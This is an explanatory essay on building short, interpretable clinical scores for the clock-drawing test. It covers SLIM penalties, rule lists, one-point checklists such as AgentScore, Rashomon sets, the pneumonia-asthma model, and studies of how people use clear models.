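A penalty on each feature does not guarantee a small model. With unweighted errors, a model that classifies everyone as healthy is wrong about 206 of the 612 people, a loss of 0.337 with no feature penalty. At a C₀ of 0.01, a model with 34 features has a penalty of 0.34 even if it classifies everyone correctly, so SLIM would never choose it. But SLIM could choose a model with 25 features if it were accurate enough, so the hard cap is needed to enforce the clinicians' limit. The doctors who worked with Ustun and Rudin on a sleep apnoea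 score also asked for a cap, of five features.

Souillard-Mandar and colleagues tried a range of values for C₀ and kept the one that predicted best on data held back from training, rather than asking clinicians to set it. This is a sensible way to get an accurate model, but the resulting C₀ does not represent how much accuracy a doctor would give up for a shorter score.

### The nine-line score

The main example is a score for memory impairment with nine yes-or-no features. The "anchor" digits are 12, 3, 6 and 9, and the other eight are non-anchor digits. If a clock face is cut into eighths starting at the 12, each eighth should contain exactly one non-anchor digit. The last column of the table shows the same score rearranged to count only faults.

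| Line | Finding | Points | Fault points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Command clock: all digits present, none repeated, in the correct order | +5 | 5 if not |
| 2 | Command clock: hour hand present | +5 | 5 if not |
| 3 | Command clock: all non-anchor digits in the correct eighth | +1 | 1 if not |
| 4 | Command clock: crossed-out digits | −3 | 3 |
| 5 | Command clock: two hands not present | −1 | 1 |
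| 6 | Command clock: more than 60 seconds to draw | −1 | 1 |
| 7 | Command clock: minute hand points to the 10 | −6 | 6 |
| 8 | Copy clock: all non-anchor digits in the correct eighth | +4 | 4 if not |
| 9 | Copy clock: numbers repeated | −3 | 3 |
| | Flag the patient if the total is | below 10 | 6 or more |

A perfect pair of clocks scores 5 + 5 + 1 + 4 = 15. If the only fault is that the minute hand points to the 10, the total is 15 − 6 = 9, which flags the patient. A patient who crosses out a digit and takes 70 seconds, but makes no other mistake, gets 15 − 3 − 1 = 11 and passes. The large penalty for this minute-hand error could produce false alarms among young adults, some of whom set the hands to 10 and 11 in the 2026 study of healthy people.

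Scoring is less clear when a digit is missing. If a patient leaves out the 6 and draws everything else correctly, line 1 fails, the total is 10, and the patient just passes. If the patient leaves out the 7 instead, the arithmetic is still trivial, but the result depends on how the clinician reads line 3. A clinician who thinks a missing 7 cannot be in its correct eighth takes off another point, which gives 9 and a flag. A clinician who checks only the digits on the page gives 10 and no flag.

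The two versions of the score make the same decision for every patient, because a total below 10 is the same as losing at least 6 of the 15 points. The fault version is easier to use because it needs no subtraction, and a perfect pair of clocks scores zero, so the clinician has nothing to add up. Both versions have nine features, so SLIM does not favor the easier one. A limit on the number of features therefore does not fully control how hard the sum is.

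### What counts as one feature

Nine features may also be an undercount. Line 1 requires that all the digits are present, that none is repeated and that they are in the right order, and counting these three conditions separately gives 11 features. Each condition applies to twelve digits, so counting every judgement about a single digit gives 36 for line 1. The positions in lines 3 and 8 add another 16, which makes more than 50, not including any judgements about the hands.

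The largest figure exaggerates the work, since people can see at a glance that a clock's numbers run in order. But the example shows how a combined feature can get around a limit on the number of features. In the extreme case, a score whose only feature is "the thousand-tree forest classifies this drawing as impaired" would satisfy any such limit. Souillard-Mandar and colleagues noticed that line 1 was unusually complex, and explain that the optimisation selected it because it separated the groups so well.

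Counting coefficients can also make a model look bigger than it is. Ustun and Rudin trained SLIM to recognise poisonous mushrooms from 113 yes-or-no features, and its score made no errors in cross-validation. The score has seven non-zero coefficients. Three of them, each worth −4 points, are for mushrooms that smell of almond, anise or nothing. A mushroom can have only one of these smells, so the three fit on one line and the whole score takes up five. The Lasso, a standard method that produces decimal weights, also made no errors but needed 21 coefficients, including one of 10.86 and several close to zero.

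The clock researchers started from manual scores, which they described by the number of rules and the one or two features in each rule. Limiting both the number of lines and the number of conditions per line seems a better measure. That limit would have allowed the mushroom score but made line 1 questionable.

### Rule lists

Souillard-Mandar and colleagues also tried rule lists, and here they limited each rule to two conditions. They used a method called Bayesian Rule Lists, which first collects combinations of features that occur often enough in the data, then looks for a good selection and order. The user states a preferred number of rules and of conditions per rule, and the method favours lists close to those numbers. For screening, lists of 4 to 7 rules were about as accurate as longer ones.

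Their list for memory impairment has five rules and a final ELSE:

| Rule | Condition | Chance of memory impairment | Conditions considered so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Command clock: minute hand within 15° of the 10 | 94% | 1 |
| 2 | Command clock: minute hand drawn outwards from the centre AND all non-anchor digits in the correct eighth | 16% | 3 |
| 3 | All hands have arrowheads pointing outwards AND more than 5 non-anchor digits on the copy clock are in the correct eighth | 24% | 5 |
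| 4 | Command clock took more than 40 seconds | 92% | 6 |
| 5 | Copy clock took less than 20 seconds | 12% | 7 |
| | Everyone else | 33% | 7 |

A patient whose minute hand points to the 10 needs one check, whereas the nine-line score always needs nine. Nobody needs more than seven.

Each rule is hard to interpret on its own because it applies only to people the earlier rules did not match. In rule 4, 92 per cent is the share with a memory disorder among people who took more than 40 seconds, whose minute hand is not on the 10, who either misplaced a digit or did not draw the minute hand outwards, and who did not match rule 3. It is not the share among everyone who took more than 40 seconds. A doctor who tells a patient "you were flagged because you took more than 40 seconds" leaves out most of the reason.

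The order of the rules can also make the predicted risk jump. Suppose a woman takes 70 seconds over the command clock. She draws the minute hand outwards to the 2, puts every digit in its correct eighth and leaves the arrowheads off the hands. Rule 2 applies, and her chance of impairment is 16 per cent. If her 4 had slipped slightly into the next eighth, rule 2 would not apply. Rule 3 would not apply either, because she drew no arrowheads, and rule 4 would put her chance at 92 per cent. In the nine-line score, the same slip lowers her total from 14 points to 13, still far from the threshold. The researchers trained both models on the same patients and features.

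A falling rule list puts the rules in order of decreasing risk. Souillard-Mandar and colleagues give one for screening for any of their three groups of disorders:

- 88 per cent if a non-anchor digit on the command clock is in the wrong eighth and a hand is missing
- otherwise 68 per cent if a non-anchor digit on the copy clock is in the wrong eighth and that clock took more than 30 seconds
- otherwise 65 per cent if the copy clock has a stray mark and fewer than four definite hooklets
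- otherwise 34 per cent if more than two digits on the copy clock are in the wrong quarter and that clock took more than 20 seconds
- otherwise 15 per cent

The researchers count five rules in it, including the final "otherwise", which they left out when they counted the Bayesian list. It has eight conditions, one more than the Bayesian list.

With the falling list, a doctor who refers everyone with a risk above 50 per cent can stop after the third rule, because nobody further down has a risk above 34 per cent. In the Bayesian list, the second-highest risk is in the fourth rule. A doctor can also read a falling list in any order, provided they check all the rules and take the highest percentage that applies, since that is always the one from the first matching rule. This does not work for the Bayesian list. However, on the same task and features, the falling list had an AUC of 0.75, against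 0.82 for a Bayesian list.

### Should every item be worth one point?

The simplest sum weights every item equally, so the clinician only has to count the items that apply. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic statistical case for equal weights in 1979. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) summarises his argument that equal weights often predict about as well as the best possible weights, especially when the data are noisy. Weights learned from a few hundred patients contain estimation errors, which can cancel out the benefit of weighting items differently.

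Equal weights can't reproduce every useful score. The nine-line clock score flags a patient whose only fault is pointing the minute hand at the 10, and passes one who crosses out a digit and draws slowly. If each fault counted one point, the first patient would score one and the second two, so no threshold could flag the first and pass the second. An equal-weight version would have to change one of those decisions or use different features.

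Ustun and Rudin show that equal weights can also make a score longer. On a breast cancer dataset, they trained a table that classifies a tumour by whether at least five of eight measurements reach 3. Its error rate was 4.8 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent for an ordinary SLIM score with two features. The difference is within the variation between test runs, and the table could use only whether each measurement reached 3. Still, the table needed four times as many measurements, although its arithmetic was easier.

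A compromise between free and equal weights is to penalize awkward numbers more heavily. Ustun and Rudin describe a variant of SLIM in which points between 1 and 10 have to improve accuracy by at least 1 per cent and points between 11 and 100 by at least 5 per cent. A team could use the same method to add an extra penalty for anything other than one point.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues insist on equal weights from the start. They define a "deployable" clinical score as one that meets five requirements:

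- it has only a few rules
- each rule is a clinically meaningful statement about routinely collected data
- the rules are yes-or-no, worth one point each, and contain little nested logic
- a clinician can work out the result by hand at the point of care
- its predictions are accurate enough for the patients concerned

They argue that widely used clinical guidelines almost always take this form. Their survey of 18 established scores only partly supports this. Eleven have six items or fewer, which fits the first requirement. But the maximum score equals the number of items in only six, as it would if every item were worth one point. Doctors use the Glasgow Coma Scale even though its three items give scores from 3 to 15.

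The program AgentScore builds checklists of up to six rules. A large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, proposes rules such as "heart rate divided by mean blood pressure is at least 1.5". It receives the names of the variables and summary statistics but no patient records. Code then tests each rule on the data and discards it if the rule alone has an AUC below 0.60, or if it picks out nearly the same ill patients as a rule already in the pool. A second LLM step can reject rules that make no clinical sense but cannot add any. A third LLM step proposes a checklist from the remaining rules and revises it based on its measured accuracy. Code sets the threshold by maximising sensitivity plus specificity.

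The researchers use a language model because there are too many possible rules to search. By their rough count, 50 variables yield 7.6 trillion rules once ratios, changes over time and simple combinations are included, and testing them all would take about 24,000 years. A complete training run cost about $1.12 in language model fees. When the researchers let the model write checklists without testing, the average AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.59.

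The AgentScore paper compares the method with others on eight tasks using American hospital records, such as predicting long stays in intensive care or predicting death among patients with heart failure. None of these tasks is screening in the strict sense.

| Method | Form of the model | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Branching questions, at most four levels | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | Decimal weights | 0.72 |
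| AutoScore | Whole-number points, total up to 100 | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | Up to six rules worth one point each | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk | Weights of −1, 0 or +1 | 0.68 |
| RiskSLIM | Weights of −1, 0 or +1 | 0.66 |
| Optimal Checklists | Up to six rules worth one point each | 0.62 |

RiskSLIM, a successor to SLIM, turns the total into a probability, and FasterRisk finds similar scores by an approximate search. Both normally use a range of small whole numbers as weights, but Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues restricted them to −1, 0 and +1 so that all the methods had similar limits. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether equal weights are as good as unequal ones. AgentScore's lead over RiskSLIM and FasterRisk probably comes from its rules, which can include new ratios and trends, while the other two use ready-made thresholds. Optimal Checklists also gives every rule one point but is limited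 to ready-made features. It had the lowest average, although it beat AgentScore on three of the eight tasks.

A six-item checklist scored within 0.01 of a logistic regression model with no limit on its number of decimal weights. Accuracy rose with the number of rules, but on many tasks it rose little after the fourth or fifth, which suggests that a limit well below 20 rules often reduces accuracy only slightly.

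A checklist in which every rule is worth one point can still give one measurement extra weight. One AgentScore checklist, for predicting death in people with cystic fibrosis, has four rules and flags anyone with two points. One rule gives a point if the patient's lung function is at most 50 per cent of the expected value, and another gives a point if it is at most 30 per cent. A patient at 28 per cent gets both points and is flagged on that measurement alone. Very poor lung function therefore counts double, although the clinician only has to count ticks.

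The researchers also tested two checklists on patients from elsewhere. One, trained on intensive care patients at one hospital, predicted deaths at another hospital better than the established SOFA and SAPS-I scores. Its AUC was about 0.74, compared with 0.76 for Optimal Checklists. The other, a cystic fibrosis checklist trained on British patients, did better than existing referral guidelines on Canadian patients, but its AUC of 0.60 was too low to be much help with an individual patient.

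Eighteen clinicians from six countries compared four AgentScore checklists with FasterRisk scores for the same tasks, and were told to assume that both predicted equally well. They found the AgentScore version easier to apply at the bedside in 71 per cent of 72 comparisons and would rather deploy it in 81 per cent. Overall, 12 preferred the AgentScore style, one preferred FasterRisk and five had no preference.

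This is some evidence that clinicians like one-point checklists, but the two sets of scores also contained different rules, and several clinicians praised AgentScore's ratios. FasterRisk was also at a disadvantage in both comparisons, because the accuracy test did not let it use its usual weights, and the FasterRisk scores shown to clinicians had harder-to-add weights such as +3 and +5. The clinicians were still fairly willing to do mental arithmetic at the bedside, rating their willingness 3.9 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for a one-point checklist. Nobody asked them to add up a score, so the study has no data on speed or mistakes.

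### When software does the arithmetic

The digital pen already takes all the measurements, and a computer can add up 200 decimal weights almost instantly, so the reason to limit a model to sums that a doctor can do by hand is not obvious. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues accept part of this objection and consider unequal weights entirely appropriate when software calculates the score in advance or the clinician has plenty of time.

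Helping clinicians remember a score seems a weak reason to keep it simple, because they can look it up. Memorability was a main reason for AgentScore's equal weights, yet the 18 clinicians rated its importance at 3.2 out of 5, which is close to neutral.

Ustun and Rudin make a better argument, based on memory. They cite George Miller's estimate that people can keep about seven things in mind at once, and other research showing that people are bad at judging how three or more variables are related. Someone who works through a few typical patients by hand can learn how a short score behaves, as the sleep doctors did when they restated their score as two short IF-THEN rules, one for men and one for women. The score must be simple enough to work out by hand, but doctors don't have to do this for every patient.

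Using few features also helps doctors check the computer's work. If the software reports six fault points on the nine-line score, all from "minute hand points to the 10", the doctor can look at the drawing and see whether the program mistook one hand for the other. With 200 features, an error in one is hard to find and its effect is hard to judge. Rounding the weights, for example from 6.13 and 0.87 to 6 and 1, hardly matters here because the computer adds them up.

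Researchers studying the clock-drawing test suggested that scores from their larger set of features could be computed automatically and still come with a reason for each result. But many clinics have no digital pen, and where staff have only paper, an ordinary pen and a watch, someone has to calculate the score by hand.

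## Understandability: choosing among equally useful features

A limit on the number of features does not determine which features a score should contain. Two nine-line scores can make nearly the same number of mistakes even if a doctor would recognise every line of one and need a page of explanation for the other. Souillard-Mandar and colleagues wanted the clearer score, even if it was slightly less accurate. To automate that choice, they had to express in numbers how clear a score was and how much accuracy they would give up for clarity.

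### A penalty for compound features

In their drawing-time example, they would use the command clock's time alone instead of the slightly more accurate combined time for both clocks. To build this preference into SLIM, the researchers arranged the features in trees, placing below each feature the ones it depends on. The combined time sits at the top of a small tree, with the two single times as its "children". Each feature j has an understandability penalty uⱼ, equal to its height in the tree, and the total penalty for a score is

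C₀ Σ 1[λⱼ ≠ 0] + C₁ Σ uⱼ 1[λⱼ ≠ 0].

The bracket equals 1 if the score uses feature j and 0 otherwise. The first sum is SLIM's usual penalty of C₀ per feature, and the second adds C₁ per unit of height.

Both clock papers define height as the number of nodes between the top of the tree and the feature. Under this definition, the combined time gets a smaller penalty than its two parts, which lie further from the top. SLIM minimises the penalty, so it would favour the combined time, the opposite of what the example requires. The researchers also write that the penalty favours features lower in the tree, which requires counting height from the bottom, so that a single time has height 0 and the combined time has height 1. The mistake is probably only in the wording, because the published nine-line score consists mostly of simple features. This is weak evidence, though, since the researchers had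 already restricted that score to their simplest features.

Counting from the bottom, the combined time costs C₀ + C₁, one clock's time costs C₀, and the two times as separate lines cost 2C₀. Suppose that C₀ is worth six wrong decisions among the 612 people in the memory comparison, that C₁ is worth three, and that the scores make these invented numbers of mistakes:

| Timing features in the score | Wrong decisions | Total with penalty, height from the bottom | Total with penalty, height from the top |
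|---|---|---|---|
| Combined time | 100 | 100 + 6 + 3 = 109 | 100 + 6 = 106 |
| Command clock's time only | 102 | 102 + 6 = 108 | 102 + 6 + 3 = 111 |
| Both times, on separate lines | 99 | 99 + 12 = 111 | 99 + 12 + 6 = 117 |

SLIM picks the option with the lowest total. If we count from the bottom, it picks the command clock's time and accepts two extra mistakes, as the researchers intended, but if we count from the top, it picks the combined time.

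The penalty can also make a score longer. Suppose the copy clock matters more, and using the command clock's time alone leads to 120 wrong decisions. The combined time then has the lowest total, 109 against 111 for the two separate lines. If the designer raises C₁ from three to nine to favor clarity, the combined time's total rises to 115, and the two separate lines have the lowest total. When accuracy is equal, the combined time has the lower penalty if C₁ is smaller than C₀, and the separate lines do if it is larger. This conflict between short scores and clear features depends on counting height from 0. If the lowest features had height 1, the penalty would be C₀ + 2C₁ for the combined time and 2C₀ + 2C₁ for its two parts, so the combined time would always have the lower penalty. The papers do not specify where the count starts.

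The penalty does little to discourage features that combine many judgements at once, because height measures the number of layers in a feature, not how many judgements each layer combines. If the three conditions in the first line of the nine-line score are that line's children, the line's penalty is C₀ + C₁, while the separate conditions have a total penalty of 3C₀. Splitting the line lowers the penalty only if C₁ is more than twice C₀. For a feature that combines twelve judgements about single digits, C₁ would have to be more than eleven times C₀.

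The researchers chose C₁, like C₀, for its accuracy on held-out data, although the purpose of the preference was to give up some accuracy.

### Pricing each feature

Ustun and Rudin describe a more general version in which each feature has its own penalty. If doctors prefer feature j to feature k, the designer sets C₀,ₖ = C₀,ⱼ + δ, where δ is the most training accuracy the doctors would give up to use j. With δ = 0.02, feature k has to improve accuracy by more than two percentage points over feature j. In the memory comparison, k has to classify at least 13 more people correctly, since 0.02 × 612 = 12.24. The tree penalty is a special case in which the extra penalty is C₁ times the height.

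A doctor can understand a surcharge. "How many more patients out of 612 would you misclassify to avoid explaining this feature?" is a strange question, but it is easier for a doctor to answer than "What should C₁ be?" A surcharge can also account for features that are hard to understand for reasons other than compound structure. For example, whether a patient's strokes end in hooklets might be low in a tree, but few general practitioners would know what it means.

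Ustun and Rudin use the same method for missing data. If M of the N patients have no value for a feature and the designer fills in estimates, the penalty for using that feature rises by M/N. With 30 missing values among 612 people, the penalty rises by 0.049, so the feature must correct more than 30 mistakes beyond what its usual penalty requires. SLIM can also enforce strict rules about which features appear together. For example, a designer could forbid a score from including both the combined time and the command clock's time, because that would count the command clock twice.

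All these penalties are weighed against accuracy on the training data. Among a few hundred candidate features, some unclear ones may classify 13 more training patients correctly by chance, enough to outweigh the penalty, and then do no better on new patients.

### How close is a tie?

The usefulness of a feature depends on what else is in the score, so it makes more sense to compare whole models. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

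R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }.

F is the collection of models being considered, L(f) is the loss of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is the tolerance. If the loss is the share of wrong decisions and θ is 0.01, the set for the 612 people contains every model that makes at most six more mistakes than the best one. The understandability rule is to choose the clearest model in the set.

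Semenova and colleagues also define the Rashomon ratio, the size of this set relative to the size of F. If F is finite, the ratio is the share of its models that are nearly as good as the best. A larger share makes it more likely that at least one of these models has few features, or clear ones, but does not guarantee it. The researchers need further assumptions to prove that a simpler model exists.

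Measuring the ratio can be difficult, so they suggest an easier check: run several standard learning methods and compare their performance. If all perform about equally well, the set may be large and it may be worth searching for a simple model. The clock data do not clearly pass this check. For memory impairment, with all features available, two methods that build a single decision tree had AUCs of 0.75 and 0.78, while the four others had 0.88 to 0.93.

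*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives reason to expect large Rashomon sets in medicine. It reports that the Rashomon ratio is often large for tabular data in healthcare and similar fields, and that noisier data lead to larger ratios. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Cynthia Rudin goes further and argues that a general trade-off between accuracy and simplicity is incompatible with the Rashomon effect. She counts as simple both optimised decision trees and generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature. A nine-line score in whole numbers meets a much stricter standard of simplicity, so her argument does not show that such a score can match the best model. Rudin also co-wrote the two papers by Semenova, so much of this case comes from one research group.

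A tolerance of zero would treat noise as a real difference. An accuracy of 0.80 measured on 612 people has a standard error of about 0.016, so a θ of 0.01 or 0.02 is small, even though comparing two models on the same people is somewhat more precise. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports a more extreme example from medical models. Accuracy differed by up to 16 per cent among models that a formal test could not separate at the 95 per cent level, with the largest difference for a neural network for breast ultrasound. Models that did well on the validation data often did worse on the test data, and vice versa. A team that picks the top model on a validation set is therefore partly selecting for luck, and may lose nothing by choosing a slightly lower-ranked model that is easier to understand.

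According to *VAR* (2025), researchers can list all the near-best models for decision trees and generalised additive models, but can only sample them for rule lists and neural networks. Programs such as TimberTrek, for trees, and GamChanger, for additive models, let people browse or edit the candidates. With a complete list, a clinic would not need to give clarity a numerical weight, because its doctors could look through the near-best models and choose one.

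Two recent studies of mental health used near-best models to test how far they could trust an explanation. *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder*, a study of adults in informal settlements in Indian cities, checked whether the three best tree-based models for each condition ranked the features in the same order. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) fitted models to repeated random resamples of its data and treated disagreement between the models as a sign that the data did not settle the question. Clock researchers could use the same method to check whether they would choose the same "most useful" timing feature with a slightly different group of patients.

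### Clearer to whom?

Under the tree penalty, a part always counts as clearer than the whole. This seems right for drawing times, since "the command clock took more than 60 seconds" is easier to explain than a sum of two times. But a feature that requires several measurements may be one familiar idea to the person using it. Doctors are used to body mass index and would find separate lines for height and weight harder to explain. On a clock, "a digit is missing" is a more natural observation than "the 7 is missing", which would count as simpler in a tree.

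The tree shows how the software calculates a feature, which is a poor guide to what a clinician already knows. The clock papers do not report any clinicians ranking the features by clarity, and family doctors might rank them differently from neuropsychologists.

In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) used a non-medical task to test whether people differ in what they find clear. They trained 92 additive models to predict demand for rental bicycles. The models had similar accuracy but differed in the number of features, the number of interactions between features, the detail of the curves, and whether some curves could only rise or only fall. The experiment had 108 participants. For one group, a learning program adjusted the choice of model to each person's responses, while a control group got no such adjustment.

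The program selected different models for different people, so no single version suited everyone best. But personalisation did not significantly improve the insights users drew from the models or their ratings of them, and both groups reported a good understanding. This is mildly reassuring for a designer who has to print the same card for every clinic, though all 92 models had at most five features and the participants were not doctors reading a patient's test.

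People also disagree about how much clarity matters. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), researchers showed models of heart attack risk to a group of experts. Regulators stressed interpretability as a matter of patient safety, while clinicians cared more about overall performance and whether the model would get regulatory approval. The clinicians also thought that explanations listing the changes that would alter a prediction would be overwhelming in practice. Clinicians might set smaller surcharges than a regulator would, and a patient who wants to know why they were referred might prefer larger ones.

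### Asthma and pneumonia

The tree penalty would not have caught the error in the pneumonia model that made asthma appear to lower the risk of death. "The patient has asthma" is clear and depends on no other feature, so its penalty would be zero even though its effect in the model went in the wrong direction.

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which on one dataset had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate program that learned readable rules found that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that when the team asked the doctors about this rule, they thought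 the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma probably noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help earlier, and they also received more aggressive treatment, often in intensive care.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they had no way of finding out what else it had learned. It might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment. Instead of using the neural network on patients, they chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could fix this by changing one weight.

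Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Their additive model, with one curve per feature and ten terms for pairs of features, had an AUC of 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest (0.846). The asthma pattern appeared again. The curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had not recognised. The researchers suspected the same cause, early and aggressive treatment.

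The curves also revealed quirks in the records that the model's AUC would not have shown. The heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91 per cent of patients because the database used 0 for anything normal or unmeasured, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The model assigned a lower risk to people with no result for a particular blood test, presumably because doctors had not ordered it for patients who looked well.

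To repair the model, a designer can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so removing one does not shift the predictions overall. Caruana advises against the apparently simpler fix of deleting asthma from the data before training. Without the asthma feature, a model could presumably learn part of the same pattern from wheezing and chronic lung disease, which the dataset also records, and the pattern would be harder to find there.

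Whether the asthma term is a mistake depends on how the model is used. As Caruana points out, an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep it, because patients with asthma did die less often. The term is dangerous only if a hospital uses the prediction to decide who gets that care. A learning algorithm trained only on past records has no information about which use is intended, but a doctor who reads the model can judge whether the term is safe for that use.

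SLIM could prevent this error, because the designer can specify the allowed points for each feature. If asthma were limited to between 0 and 10 points, it could not lower a patient's score. But this works only for errors that someone has anticipated, and the 1990s team learned about the asthma pattern by reading a rule.

The additive model has 56 terms, nearly three times the clock researchers' limit of 20 features, and no doctor could compute it by hand. Researchers still understood it well enough to find several faults, by examining one curve at a time without the time pressure of seeing a patient. A model therefore doesn't have to be short for people to understand and correct it, although a short one is quicker to read.

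### Do people use small, clear models better?

The pneumonia case is only one example, and the researchers involved were looking for problems. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran a series of experiments with 3,800 people to test whether ordinary users benefit from seeing inside a model. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model that used either two or eight features and was either clear, with its weights displayed, or a black box.

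In the first experiment, 1,250 people each saw one of these four versions or no model. The two-feature and eight-feature models had nearly identical accuracy, and their rounded predictions were the same for the ten ordinary apartments in the test, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

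People with the clear two-feature model were much better at guessing their model's predictions than people in the other groups (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). But they did not follow those predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). Following the model more closely would have helped them, because on average the model alone was more accurate than the people using it.

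The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was chosen to make the model predict badly. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bedrooms to bathrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people with a black box (F(1,994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, gave the same results. In both experiments, the clear model with eight features led to the least accurate estimates for ordinary apartments, and the researchers suspect that it gave participants too much information to take in.

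The last two experiments support that explanation. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before learning there was a model, and those with a clear model then corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that an apartment had an unusual layout, and for them the disadvantage of the clear model essentially disappeared.

The participants were members of the public doing paid online tasks, and doctors may behave differently. But a doctor using a screening score faces a similar problem. The nine-line clock score subtracts a point if the command clock takes more than 60 seconds, and a patient with an arthritic hand may well take that long for reasons unrelated to memory. The doctor has to look at the patient as well as the score to notice this. The third experiment suggests that doctors should form their own impression of the drawing before adding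 up the points.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) examined what makes a small model hard to use. They wrote decision sets, which are unordered lists of IF-THEN rules, for recommending recipes or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on previous knowledge. Participants worked out a recommendation, checked one, or said whether it would change if one fact about the alien changed. The researchers varied the length of the rule set, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same condition recurred.

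Each extra line added about one second to the time people needed for a correct answer, while each new concept added about six. Repeating a condition made no significant difference. People were faster when the rules spelled out each concept in full every time than when the rules named it and defined it once, by about 13 seconds in the medical version and 8 in the recipe version. The researchers had expected the opposite. Length and new concepts had no significant effect on accuracy. People were slower and made more mistakes when asked what would happen if a fact changed than when asked to work out the answer.

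Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. The people who would have struggled most are therefore missing from the results, so the experiment probably understates how much complexity affects accuracy.

The finding about names partly supports the tree penalty, because a compound feature is a new concept that the user has to unpack. The support is partial because the concepts behind that finding were arbitrary and new to everyone, whereas a clinician already knows what it means for the numbers on a clock to be in order. For the nine-line score, the harder concepts are probably "non-anchor digit" and "correct eighth", which may be new to a family doctor. If the estimates carried over, these two terms would take about 12 seconds to absorb and the nine lines would take about 9. A limit on the number of features does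 not count the two definitions.

Lage and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from a decision set than from a rule list, perhaps because the rules in a list depend on their order. The 2015 clock paper names rule lists as one of two understandable forms of model, so this experiment is evidence against part of its definition.

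Most of the evidence from clinicians is about their preferences. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), 32 clinicians, most of them nurses, compared several ways of explaining a program's predictions and strongly preferred explanations in ordinary sentences. The study did not vary the size of the model. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues asked clinicians to compare AgentScore checklists with FasterRisk scores, but they also collected only preferences. In the apartment experiments, people said they were more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, but they followed both to the same extent.

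## Ease of verification: features a clinician can check by eye

A doctor can understand every line of a score and still get the wrong answer because one of its inputs is wrong. When the nine-line score flags a patient only because the minute hand points to the 10, a doctor can check the position of the hand on the drawing, the arithmetic, and whether the usual reason for this mistake fits the patient. Ease of verification concerns only the first check, whether the feature's value is correct.

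Feature values can easily be wrong, because if the software mislabels one pen stroke, it can create or hide a fault. Souillard-Mandar and colleagues trained their models on tests whose stroke labels people had independently reviewed. A busy clinic might skip that review, so errors are probably more common in everyday use than in the research data.

### Visible features and exact features

A feature is visible if a clinician can judge it from the finished drawing without instruments. It is exact if its written definition determines its value for any drawing. A feature can have either property without the other.

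| Feature | Visible on paper | Exactly defined |
|---|---|---|
| Hour hand present | Yes | Yes, apart from a few odd cases |
| Clock face "without gross distortion" | Yes | No |
| Eccentricity of the ellipse fitted to the clock face | No | Yes |
| A neural network's internal number for the drawing | No | No |

Two clinicians can disagree about whether a lopsided clock face is grossly distorted. Eccentricity avoids this disagreement because it is calculated as √(1 − (b/a)²), where a is half the length of the ellipse and b is half its width. A circle scores 0 and flatter shapes approach 1. But nobody can judge an eccentricity of 0.6 by eye, and the scale is not intuitive, since a face only 5 per cent narrower than it is long already scores 0.31.

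Rewriting a feature's definition can make it easier to check. For example, an eccentricity of at most 0.6 is the same as a width of at least four fifths of the length, which a clinician can check with a ruler in a few seconds.

The neural network's number cannot be rewritten as a definition that the clinician can compare with the drawing. The software produces the same number every time for the same picture, but the clinician can only accept that number or ignore it.

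Even "hour hand present" is ambiguous in odd cases, because its definition doesn't say how to identify a lone hand. Suppose a patient draws two perfect clocks, except that the command clock has a single medium-length hand pointing at the 12. A clinician who calls it the hour hand deducts one point for the missing minute hand, and the patient passes with 14. A clinician who calls it the minute hand deducts six points, and the total of 9 flags the patient.

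### From "slight errors" to degrees

Manual clock scores often use phrases like "gross distortion". The clock item in the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a widely used 30-point test of thinking, allows "only minor distortion" of the circle and asks for an hour hand "clearly shorter" than the minute hand. To use seven manual systems as a benchmark on their own data, Souillard-Mandar and colleagues replaced such phrases with computations and called the results operationalised scoring systems.

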